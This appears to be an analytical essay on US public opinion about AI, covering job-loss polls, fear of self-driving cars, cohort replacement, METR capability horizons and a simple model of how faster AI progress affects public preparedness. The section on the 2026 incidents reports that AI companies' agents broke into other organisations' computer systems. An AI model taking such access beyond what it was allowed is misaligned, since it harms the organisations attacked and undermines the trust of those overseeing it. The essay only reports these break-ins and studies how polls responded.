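People are also much more pessimistic about other workers' job prospects than their own. Pew found that 71% of adults expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, according to WOWO's *More Americans Fear Technology Could Take Their Jobs, Gallup Finds*. A Fox News poll, which SAN also reports, found that 59% of registered voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates within five years, but 69% of employed voters were not concerned about losing their own jobs. The ABC poll found a similar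 gap beyond employment, with 57% thinking AI was bad for society and 49% thinking it was bad for them personally.

This gap is evidence that people's views about AI and society come largely from the news. If people generalised from their own experience, their answers about themselves and about the country would be closer. The gap could also arise because people are optimistic about themselves on almost every subject. Either way, personal experience has only a limited influence on what people tell pollsters about the country. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about other aspects of it. Worry about jobs might spread to those other aspects, or some people might be pessimistic in general.

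### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the form of AI that people can most easily imagine killing them. The AAA, an American motoring organisation, has surveyed drivers about them since 2016 and reports how many would be afraid to ride in one:

| Survey | Afraid |
| --- | --- |
| 2016 | 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
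| January 2025 | 61% |

The 2016 figure comes from Automotive Fleet, the 2017 figures from Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018), and the 2018 figure from AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018). The next two figures come from CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*, and the last two from F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). The later surveys count unsure drivers separately, about a quarter of the total in 2023, so the early and late figures may not be strictly comparable.

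In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed someone. The AAA surveyed drivers shortly afterwards and found that the share who were afraid of self-driving cars had risen 10 percentage points since December. The share rose most among millennials, from 49% to 64%, according to MIT Technology Review. Hardly any of the drivers surveyed could have ridden in a driverless car, so if the crash caused the change, news alone was enough to shift opinion within months.

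It is less clear that the crash caused the 10-point rise in fear. Fear fell by 15 points during 2017 and rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2023, and no single famous crash explains either change. Because fear moves this much in ordinary years, a 10-point rise after an accident is suggestive at best. Other crashes also made news that spring, and the AAA blamed "high-profile incidents" rather than a single crash.

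Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. Selection must explain part of the gap, since someone who is terrified of driverless cars won't get into one. Even if riding explained all of it, the effect on national opinion would be small so far. Riders are 5% of adults, so a 35-point increase among them would add less than 2 points to the national figure, which is 7%.

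In a survey by Cox Automotive, a car-industry services company, 83% of riders said their view of self-driving cars improved after riding in one, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). But people are poor judges of how much their own opinions have changed, as the polls after Three Mile Island showed.

Cox's sample is also odd. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports that 18% of respondents said they had used a robotaxi, or driverless taxi, more than three times Pew's figure from earlier in the year. Robotaxis spread during 2026, but probably not that fast. Careless respondents who say yes to everything may have inflated the number, in which case some of the 83% had not taken the rides they described.

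Residents of a city full of robotaxis would be better evidence than passengers. People in San Francisco see the cars every day whether or not they like them, so self-selection matters much less. If fear fell there but held steady in similar cities without robotaxis, mere familiarity would be the likely cause. National surveys can't show this because most respondents live nowhere near a robotaxi.

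### The incidents of 2026

From July 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Almost everyone who heard about the break-ins did so through the news, and Reuters/Ipsos polls from before and after the disclosures can be used to test how that news affected opinion.

In October 2026, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, about the same share as in August 2025, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The 2025 poll had 4,446 respondents, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025), and the 2026 poll had 3,526 voters among its 4,506 adults. Each had a margin of error of about 2 points, so the margin on the change is nearly 3. The incidents, the closest AI had yet come to getting out of control, therefore had little or no visible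 effect on the share of voters who thought it could.

Agreement at 62% still had plenty of room to rise, since 84% of voters in the same October poll called AI a threat to American workers. That makes a ceiling effect, where so many people already agree that the number can barely rise, a less likely explanation. A 3-point rise could have gone undetected, and it would have meant persuading about one in 13 of the 38% of voters who didn't already agree. Unless other voters moved in the opposite direction, the incidents can't have persuaded many more than that.

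But the 38% may be unusually hard to persuade. Films and three years of warnings had already reached most people who were open to the idea, and those still unconvinced in August 2025 may have had firm reasons. Growing alarm among the 62% also wouldn't show up, just as it wouldn't in Pew's question about concern.

In another Reuters/Ipsos question, the share of adults who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose slightly, from 36% in August to 39% in a poll that ended on September 20, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. It was the highest figure since the question began in March. The poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. If the August sample was similar, the margin on the change is about 4 points, so the rise could be due to chance. The figure had room to rise further, because only 11% called AI's impact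 positive and the other half were unsure or gave no answer.

If the rise was real, it could have had many causes besides the incidents. In September an Anthropic researcher publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, one of his colleagues put the chance of that above 10% within a decade, and the heads of the major AI companies called for a slowdown. In the same poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news of those calls. Candidates in the midterm campaign were also attacking data centres. By September, nobody could separate the effect of the break-ins from that of the warnings, some of which were reactions to the break-ins.

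The largest shift in the Reuters/Ipsos polls was on using AI to choose targets for military strikes, a subject only loosely related to the incidents. The share of voters who said the government should not do this rose from 49% in August 2025 to 57% in October 2026. That is well above the margin of error, so these polls could detect a change of opinion. The rise might reflect the war in the Middle East, which worried many Americans that spring, or growing distrust of AI's reliability, to which the incidents may have contributed.

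The incidents may have raised the priority people give to AI more than their concern about it. AI rose quickly up the list of priorities in Navigator Research's polls between August and October, while the Reuters/Ipsos figure on losing control was the same as a year earlier. People who already thought AI could be dangerous may have started to think it was urgent, though the election campaign could also explain the rise.

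Pollsters could test this better by questioning the same people shortly before and after an incident. Annenberg's second survey ended on July 19, too early to capture much of the reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, so it can serve as a baseline. A third survey of the same panel would show who changed their minds over the summer, and whether heavy users or non-users reacted more strongly.

Even a perfect before-and-after survey would measure only the effect of news, because the agents attacked companies and few Americans personally lost anything. How people react to reading about a break-in at Hugging Face may be a poor guide to how they would react if an agent emptied their bank accounts.

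## Elapsed time, and what happens if AI progress speeds up

If public opinion takes years to form, faster progress in AI could bring dangerous systems before most people have thought about them. The argument goes like this:

1. The public needs calendar time to form an opinion about a new technology.
2. Faster AI progress does not shorten the time it needs.
3. So if progress speeds up, the public will be less prepared when AI reaches any given level of capability.

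In a well-prepared public, many people have heard of the danger, understand it, worry about it, rank it above other issues and want rules.

Progress has probably already sped up at Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, worked there from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

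### What time does by itself

National opinion can shift over time even if nobody changes their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views come of age. This is called cohort replacement.

We can use Pew's figures to estimate roughly how much of the 15-point rise in concern between November 2021 and June 2026 came from young people replacing older adults who died. This estimate assumes that 7 of every 100 adults died in that time and 7 people who had turned 18 took their places, which is close to the American rate. Pew doesn't report on those two groups, but people aged 65 and over in 2021 can stand in for those who died, and people under 30 in 2026 for those who turned 18. McClain and Park found that 43% of the older group and 55% of the younger group were more concerned than excited.

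Cohort replacement: 7 × (0.55 − 0.43) = 0.8 points

Changes of mind among the other 93: 15 − 0.8 = 14.2 points

Even the 0.8 points aren't due to time alone, because the newcomers grew up with ChatGPT in the news. If they had held the views that people under 30 held in 2021, when 31% were more concerned, the calculation would be:

7 × (0.31 − 0.43) = −0.8 points

So if nothing had happened after 2021 except births, birthdays and funerals, concern would have fallen slightly.

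Cohort replacement changes public opinion slowly, even when the generations disagree sharply. At this rate, new adults replace about 1.5% of the adult population each year, so even if every newcomer held an opinion that everyone who died had rejected, overall support for it would rise by only 1.5 points a year. With a 12-point gap like the one above, a 10-point shift would take more than 50 years.

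Elapsed time could also change opinion by letting adults gradually reconsider their views. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested how often adults do this using the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Its overlapping panels between 2006 and 2014 interviewed the same people three times, two years apart. The 183 items they examined covered politics, race, religion, family life and habits such as going to bars.

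Kiley and Vaisey compared two explanations for why people's answers change. In the first, a person changes her mind, and her new opinion becomes the starting point for the next change. In the second, she has a settled opinion, and her answers depart from it only because of a passing mood or a mistake. A third interview helps to distinguish the two, because people who really changed their minds between the first and second interviews should give the new answer again, while people with settled opinions whose answers changed should repeat the new one only about half the time.

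One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all those changes had been noise, about 129 people would have repeated the new answer at the third interview, and 147 did. So there is evidence of lasting change for only about 18 people, or less than 1% of the sample.

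Most of the other questions gave similar results. For most items, less than 1% of adults changed their views lastingly within two years, and the share never exceeded 5%. For 75 of the 183 items, there was no evidence of lasting change. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, a later preprint, reports that sociologists of culture have converged on much the same conclusion, while accepting that some people's views shift substantially.

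The exceptions matter for AI. All six questions on gay rights showed lasting change, which Kiley and Vaisey link to the issue's prominence in those years. Support for legalizing marijuana was also rising, but mainly because younger cohorts were replacing older ones. The two trends look alike in national totals, but many people had changed their minds about gay rights and few had about marijuana. Answers could also change lastingly when what the question asked about had changed. Confidence in the leaders of the executive branch moved most of all, because a new president took office between two of the interviews. AI may belong in this group, because the term meant something different to most people in 2023 than it had a year earlier.

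The jump in concern after ChatGPT was far larger than anything Kiley and Vaisey found. A 14-point rise requires at least 14% of adults to switch to "more concerned" within eight months, and the share who are more concerned has stayed up for almost three years. Few people probably had a settled opinion of AI in 2022 to return to. If people have one now, it may be as hard to change as their opinions on most other subjects, which would help explain the plateau and would mean that time hardens opinions about AI more than it forms them.

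Younger people's opinions seem to take longer to settle. Kiley and Vaisey found 22 items on which age made a consistent difference, and on most of them people under about 30 were more likely to change their answers lastingly. For a few, such as whether most people can be trusted, they found no evidence of change after 30. Some of Pew's results look similar. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expect AI to mean fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%, according to McClain and Park, but only from 58% to 63% among people aged 65 and over. However, people aged 50 to 64 became much less concerned about AI after 2023, so their opinions can't all have settled.

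A panel that lasts four years may also miss changes that follow big events in a person's life. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six long-running panels to argue that early experience has a strong and lasting influence, but that adults can still change after major transitions. Losing a career to software would presumably be such a transition.

### Years without exposure

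Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, shows that years can pass with little public notice of a new technology. The US government had funded a national research programme since the early 2000s, and companies were putting the materials in products. Pollsters still found that few Americans claimed to know much about it, according to *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

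The few who claimed to know about nanotechnology were much more likely than others to think its benefits outweighed its risks, just as people who know about AI tend to be more optimistic about it. Many observers inferred that support would grow with awareness, an idea known as the familiarity hypothesis. Researchers at Yale Law School's Cultural Cognition Project and their colleagues tested it in an experiment on about 1,800 Americans. About 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology before the study, but 90% immediately had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits.

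In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), balanced information about the technology did not make people more favorable to it overall. Given the same information, people with pro-commerce values tended to conclude that the benefits outweighed the risks, while people with egalitarian values, who are more sensitive to environmental and technological dangers, focused on the risks. People who already knew about nanotechnology probably liked it because people who like new technology read about it. Surveys of chatbot users have the same selection problem.

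According to the Nanotechnology Project, John Gastil, a University of Washington professor who worked on the experiment, thought that once nanotechnology had a higher profile, attitudes toward it might divide as they had over nuclear power and climate change. Nanotechnology never became a major political issue, so his idea hasn't been tested.

This is good evidence that time alone produces little awareness, but it covers only one technology, and that technology had no famous accident to draw attention to it. Almost everyone has now heard of AI, so the experiment's result is more relevant. People who have had years to think about a technology, but no reason to, apply their values to whatever they hear first instead of forming a considered opinion. Climate change had far more publicity over far more years, but public opinion about it didn't develop much better. Awareness became nearly universal,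 while worry rose and fell.

### Elections come on fixed dates

The claim that public opinion needs calendar time is strongest for votes. Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years. Suppose Carol, the dental receptionist, decides in December 2026 that AI needs strict rules after all. She can tell a pollster that afternoon, but she must wait 23 months, until the next federal election in November 2028, to vote for a member of Congress who agrees with her.

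How much happens between elections depends on the pace of AI progress. METR measures capability by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. This length has doubled about every seven months on average since 2019, and about every four months recently. Over the 24 months between elections, it would grow 11-fold at the slower rate and 64-fold at the faster one.

Public opinion can affect policy between federal elections. Legislators read polls, states hold votes in other years, and towns can put a question on the ballot when enough residents sign a petition, as dozens did over data centres in 2026. But a town can't regulate how a company trains its models.

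### Would experience also come sooner?

One objection to this argument is that faster AI progress would also make public opinion form faster, because opinion responds to events and to people's use of AI. Concern jumped within eight months of ChatGPT's release, and support for nuclear power fell within weeks of Three Mile Island. If AI incidents, layoffs and new products arrive in two years instead of four, the public's reactions might too. By the time AI reached a given level, people would have seen as much as they would have if progress had been slower.

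OpenAI has used a similar idea to defend its releases. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in 2023, argues for releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. People would then have time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks themselves, and put regulation in place "while the stakes are relatively low". If a company instead built in private and released something very powerful all at once, society might have only one chance to handle it well.

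OpenAI said it would "significantly change" its plans if the harms of release began to outweigh the benefits. It also thought that slowing down might be important to give society time to adapt, even if the technical safety problems were solved. So OpenAI doesn't deny that the public needs calendar time, but argues that people use that time better when they have experience with AI.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* set out the main objections a few months after ChatGPT's release. If a company really wanted society to adapt gradually, he wrote, it would release one system, wait until people had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release the next. Instead, OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February, and was about to announce GPT-4, even though, he argued, nobody thought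 society had adapted to any of them.

Alexander also argued that harmless chatbots "burn timeline", because the research and investment behind them bring dangerous systems closer. In about a year, the forecasting site Metaculus had moved its estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. He suspected that this was an overreaction, but if it was right, people working on AI safety had 8 years left instead of 20, and so did the public.

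Alexander also considered reasons why faster progress now might leave more time later. One is that careful companies could build a lead over careless ones and use it to work on safety just before the dangerous stage. Another is that early research uses up the easy improvements, so later progress depends on buying more computers, which is slow and hard to hide. The reason most relevant to public opinion is what he calls the fire alarm argument, which holds that sooner or later an AI will do something frightening but survivable, and everyone will then agree to act. On this argument, speeding up now helps if it makes that event happen five years before the real danger instead of five months.

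Alexander doubted all three, partly because they require so much to go right. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months, so leads had not lasted. The fire alarm argument also requires governments to respond sensibly to the alarm. That argument has been partly tested since he wrote. After the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, voters were about as likely as before to think AI could get out of control, though more people named AI as a priority. A more serious incident might work better as an alarm, but it would also do more damage.

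Gradual release is also separate from slow progress, though the case for it is sometimes mistaken for a case about speed. If a company releases every model promptly while progress is very fast, the public sees everything but has little time to react to any of it. Slow progress gives people more time, but they still see less if companies keep their best models to themselves.

Even now, the public can't use some AI models, so people can't form opinions about them from experience. Infobae reports that METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was higher than the 1.7 times the company had published, because METR counted models that Anthropic hadn't yet released.

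People still disagree about how gradual AI releases need to be. OpenAI later described its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, as "outsized caution", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, replied that releasing GPT-2 in stages was an example of the gradual approach. More recently, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* proposed an organisation that would let the world slow frontier development when needed, so that "societal resilience" can keep pace. It also says that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

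### Capability set against concern

If opinion followed AI's capabilities, concern should have grown enormously since 2023. METR's best-known measure of capability is the 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, judged by how long it takes a human expert, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. The table sets Pew's figures beside the horizon of a leading model of the time:

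| Pew survey | More concerned than excited | Model | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2022 | 38% | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| August 2023 | 52% | GPT-4 | about 4 minutes |
| June 2026 | 52% | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours |

The first two horizons come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Concern rose by 14 points as the horizon grew from 30 seconds to 4 minutes, which is three doublings, but didn't rise at all as it grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, which is almost eight.

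This is evidence against the reply that experience would simply come sooner, but the comparison has several problems. One is that the recent horizons are very imprecise. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Lee points out that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. A newer set of tests doesn't fully solve this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

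Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold. About three of the eight doublings since GPT-4 fall in the 2-to-30-minute range. In the other five, AI became able to do harder tasks, but public concern didn't track those doublings either.

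A larger problem is that METR's tasks are neater than real work. Most involve programming, machine learning or computer security, and a computer can check the answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues, largely from OpenAI's internal data, that real-world capability is growing much more slowly and that the gap is widening. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Even in October, the agents failed more than half the time on these tasks, which are far shorter than 16 hours.

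METR's November 2026 update found similar limits. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These objections lower the estimated growth in capability but don't eliminate it. An agent that doubles its success rate in seven months is still improving quickly, and public concern didn't change nearly as fast.

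A better explanation for the mismatch is that most people never encounter the capabilities METR measures. They use chatbots mainly to search for information, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). Someone who asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg gets much the same answer from a model with a 4-minute horizon as from one with a 16-hour horizon. A programmer would notice the difference at once, and so might a person who loses a job because of it. ChatGPT, by contrast, was a new kind of product that anyone could try in a minute. If opinion responds to novelty that people can see, fast progress would bring a quick response when the public can see what is new, and almost none otherwise.

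The flat line also doesn't prove that people ignored eight doublings, since Pew's total can hide growing alarm and opposite movements among groups.

### An illustrative model

A simple formula shows how much the argument depends on what moves opinion:

Change in opinion = a × T + b × C

T is the number of years until AI reaches a given level of capability, and C is how much capability it gains in that time. Opinion moves a points each year regardless of events, and b points for each step in capability. Nobody has measured a or b, so the values below are invented to show how the formula works.

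Suppose that a is 2 points a year, that AI will reach the level in 4 years, and that the gain in capability will add 6 points. Opinion then moves by 2 × 4 + 6 = 14 points. If AI progresses twice as fast, it reaches the same level in 2 years. The part from time falls from 8 points to 4, while the part from capability stays at 6 because the gain in capability is the same.

The table applies METR's range for the acceleration at Anthropic, as if the whole industry had sped up by that much:

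| Speed of progress | Years to reach the level | Points from time | Points from capability | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 4 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 1.3 times | 3.1 | 6.2 | 6 | 12.2 |
| 2 times | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 times | 1.3 | 2.7 | 6 | 8.7 |

The public is less prepared at every higher speed, but by no more than the 8 points that elapsed time would have added. Higher speed makes no difference if elapsed time has no effect on opinion, but doubling the speed halves the change in opinion if only elapsed time matters.

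If AI reaches the level three months sooner, public opinion would shift 0.5 points less (2 points a year × 0.25 years), a difference too small for a poll of 1,000 people to detect. A three-month pause would also gain only half a point, so a short pause would need a better justification than giving public opinion time to drift.

Two points a year is probably high for a. Before ChatGPT, British belief that AI might cause extinction grew by about a third of a point a year, and Americans' expectation of harm from global warming has grown by about 0.7 points a year. Both rates include the effects of events in those years. If a is 0.7, doubling the speed of AI progress over the same four years would reduce the increase by only 1.4 points.

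The formula can't describe what has happened so far, as the two periods in Pew's series show. Concern rose by 14 points over 0.63 years and three doublings, then by nothing over 2.89 years and about eight doublings:

0.63a + 3b = 14

2.89a + 8b = 0

The solution is b ≈ 11 and a ≈ −31, which means each doubling would add 11 points to concern and each year without progress would subtract 31. That is absurd, so at least one of the formula's assumptions is wrong, most likely that each step in capability has the same effect. If the public reacts strongly to its first contact with a new kind of AI and weakly to improvements in it, the jump and the plateau both make sense.

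Under that version, faster AI progress would hardly change how concerned the public is when AI reaches a given capability. But slower progress would leave the public no better prepared. The systems would become more dangerous while the share of people concerned stayed at about half, and the extra years would help only if someone used them to prepare.

### The cost of a lag

Even if time alone adds nothing, faster progress would leave the public further behind if people take a while to react. News has to reach them, they have to try the product or see what it does to their workplace, and they talk it over with friends. Suppose the whole process takes six months. The number of doublings that the public hasn't yet reacted to is then the lag divided by the doubling time:

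Doubling every 7 months: 6 ÷ 7 = 0.9 doublings

Doubling every 4 months: 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 doublings

If the best AI can complete 16-hour tasks and the public reacts six months late, it would be reacting to AI that could complete 9-hour tasks in the slower case and 6-hour tasks in the faster one. The six-month lag is another invented figure. Opinion moved within weeks after a reactor accident, while the reaction to ChatGPT took up to eight months, and a reaction that has to wait for a federal election can take two years.

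This version of the argument is harder to answer than the one about drift because it assumes only that people don't react instantly. It holds even if only events and use change people's minds. It would fail only if the lag shrank as fast as the doubling time. News of a dramatic incident already reaches most people within a day or two, so that part of the lag can't shrink much further. The slower parts, such as forming a campaign group or passing a bill, mostly involve people meeting and arguing.

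### What the model omits

The formula treats every gain in opinion as permanent, but reactions to events fade, and they have less time to fade between events when AI progress is fast. Suppose each AI incident adds 10 points to concern, and 4 of those points fade evenly over the following year, roughly as happened after Three Mile Island. If a second incident comes a year after the first, concern reaches 6 + 10 = 16 points above its starting level. If it comes after six months, concern reaches 8 + 10 = 18. So several incidents in quick succession could push concern higher than the same incidents spread over a decade.

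The public can also become less ready to act over time, as it did when the parties moved apart over climate change. A bipartisan law on AI might be easier to pass before the parties have moved that far apart on it than after ten years of debate. In the formula, a would then be positive for concern and negative for the chance of agreement.

The model also omits competition for attention. If AI speeds up the economy and the news as well, it may create several other urgent problems at once, and voters might rank lost jobs or a war above the risk of losing control of AI.

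The largest omission may be that public concern matters only if people can act on it. Kiley and Vaisey found that changes in behavior, such as attending church or switching party, lasted better than changes in private attitudes, probably because other people and institutions help sustain them. By that logic, people who join a local group about AI are likely to stay engaged longer than people who tell a pollster they are worried. Groups need members, money and meeting places before they can influence a law, and getting these takes months even when everybody is already alarmed.
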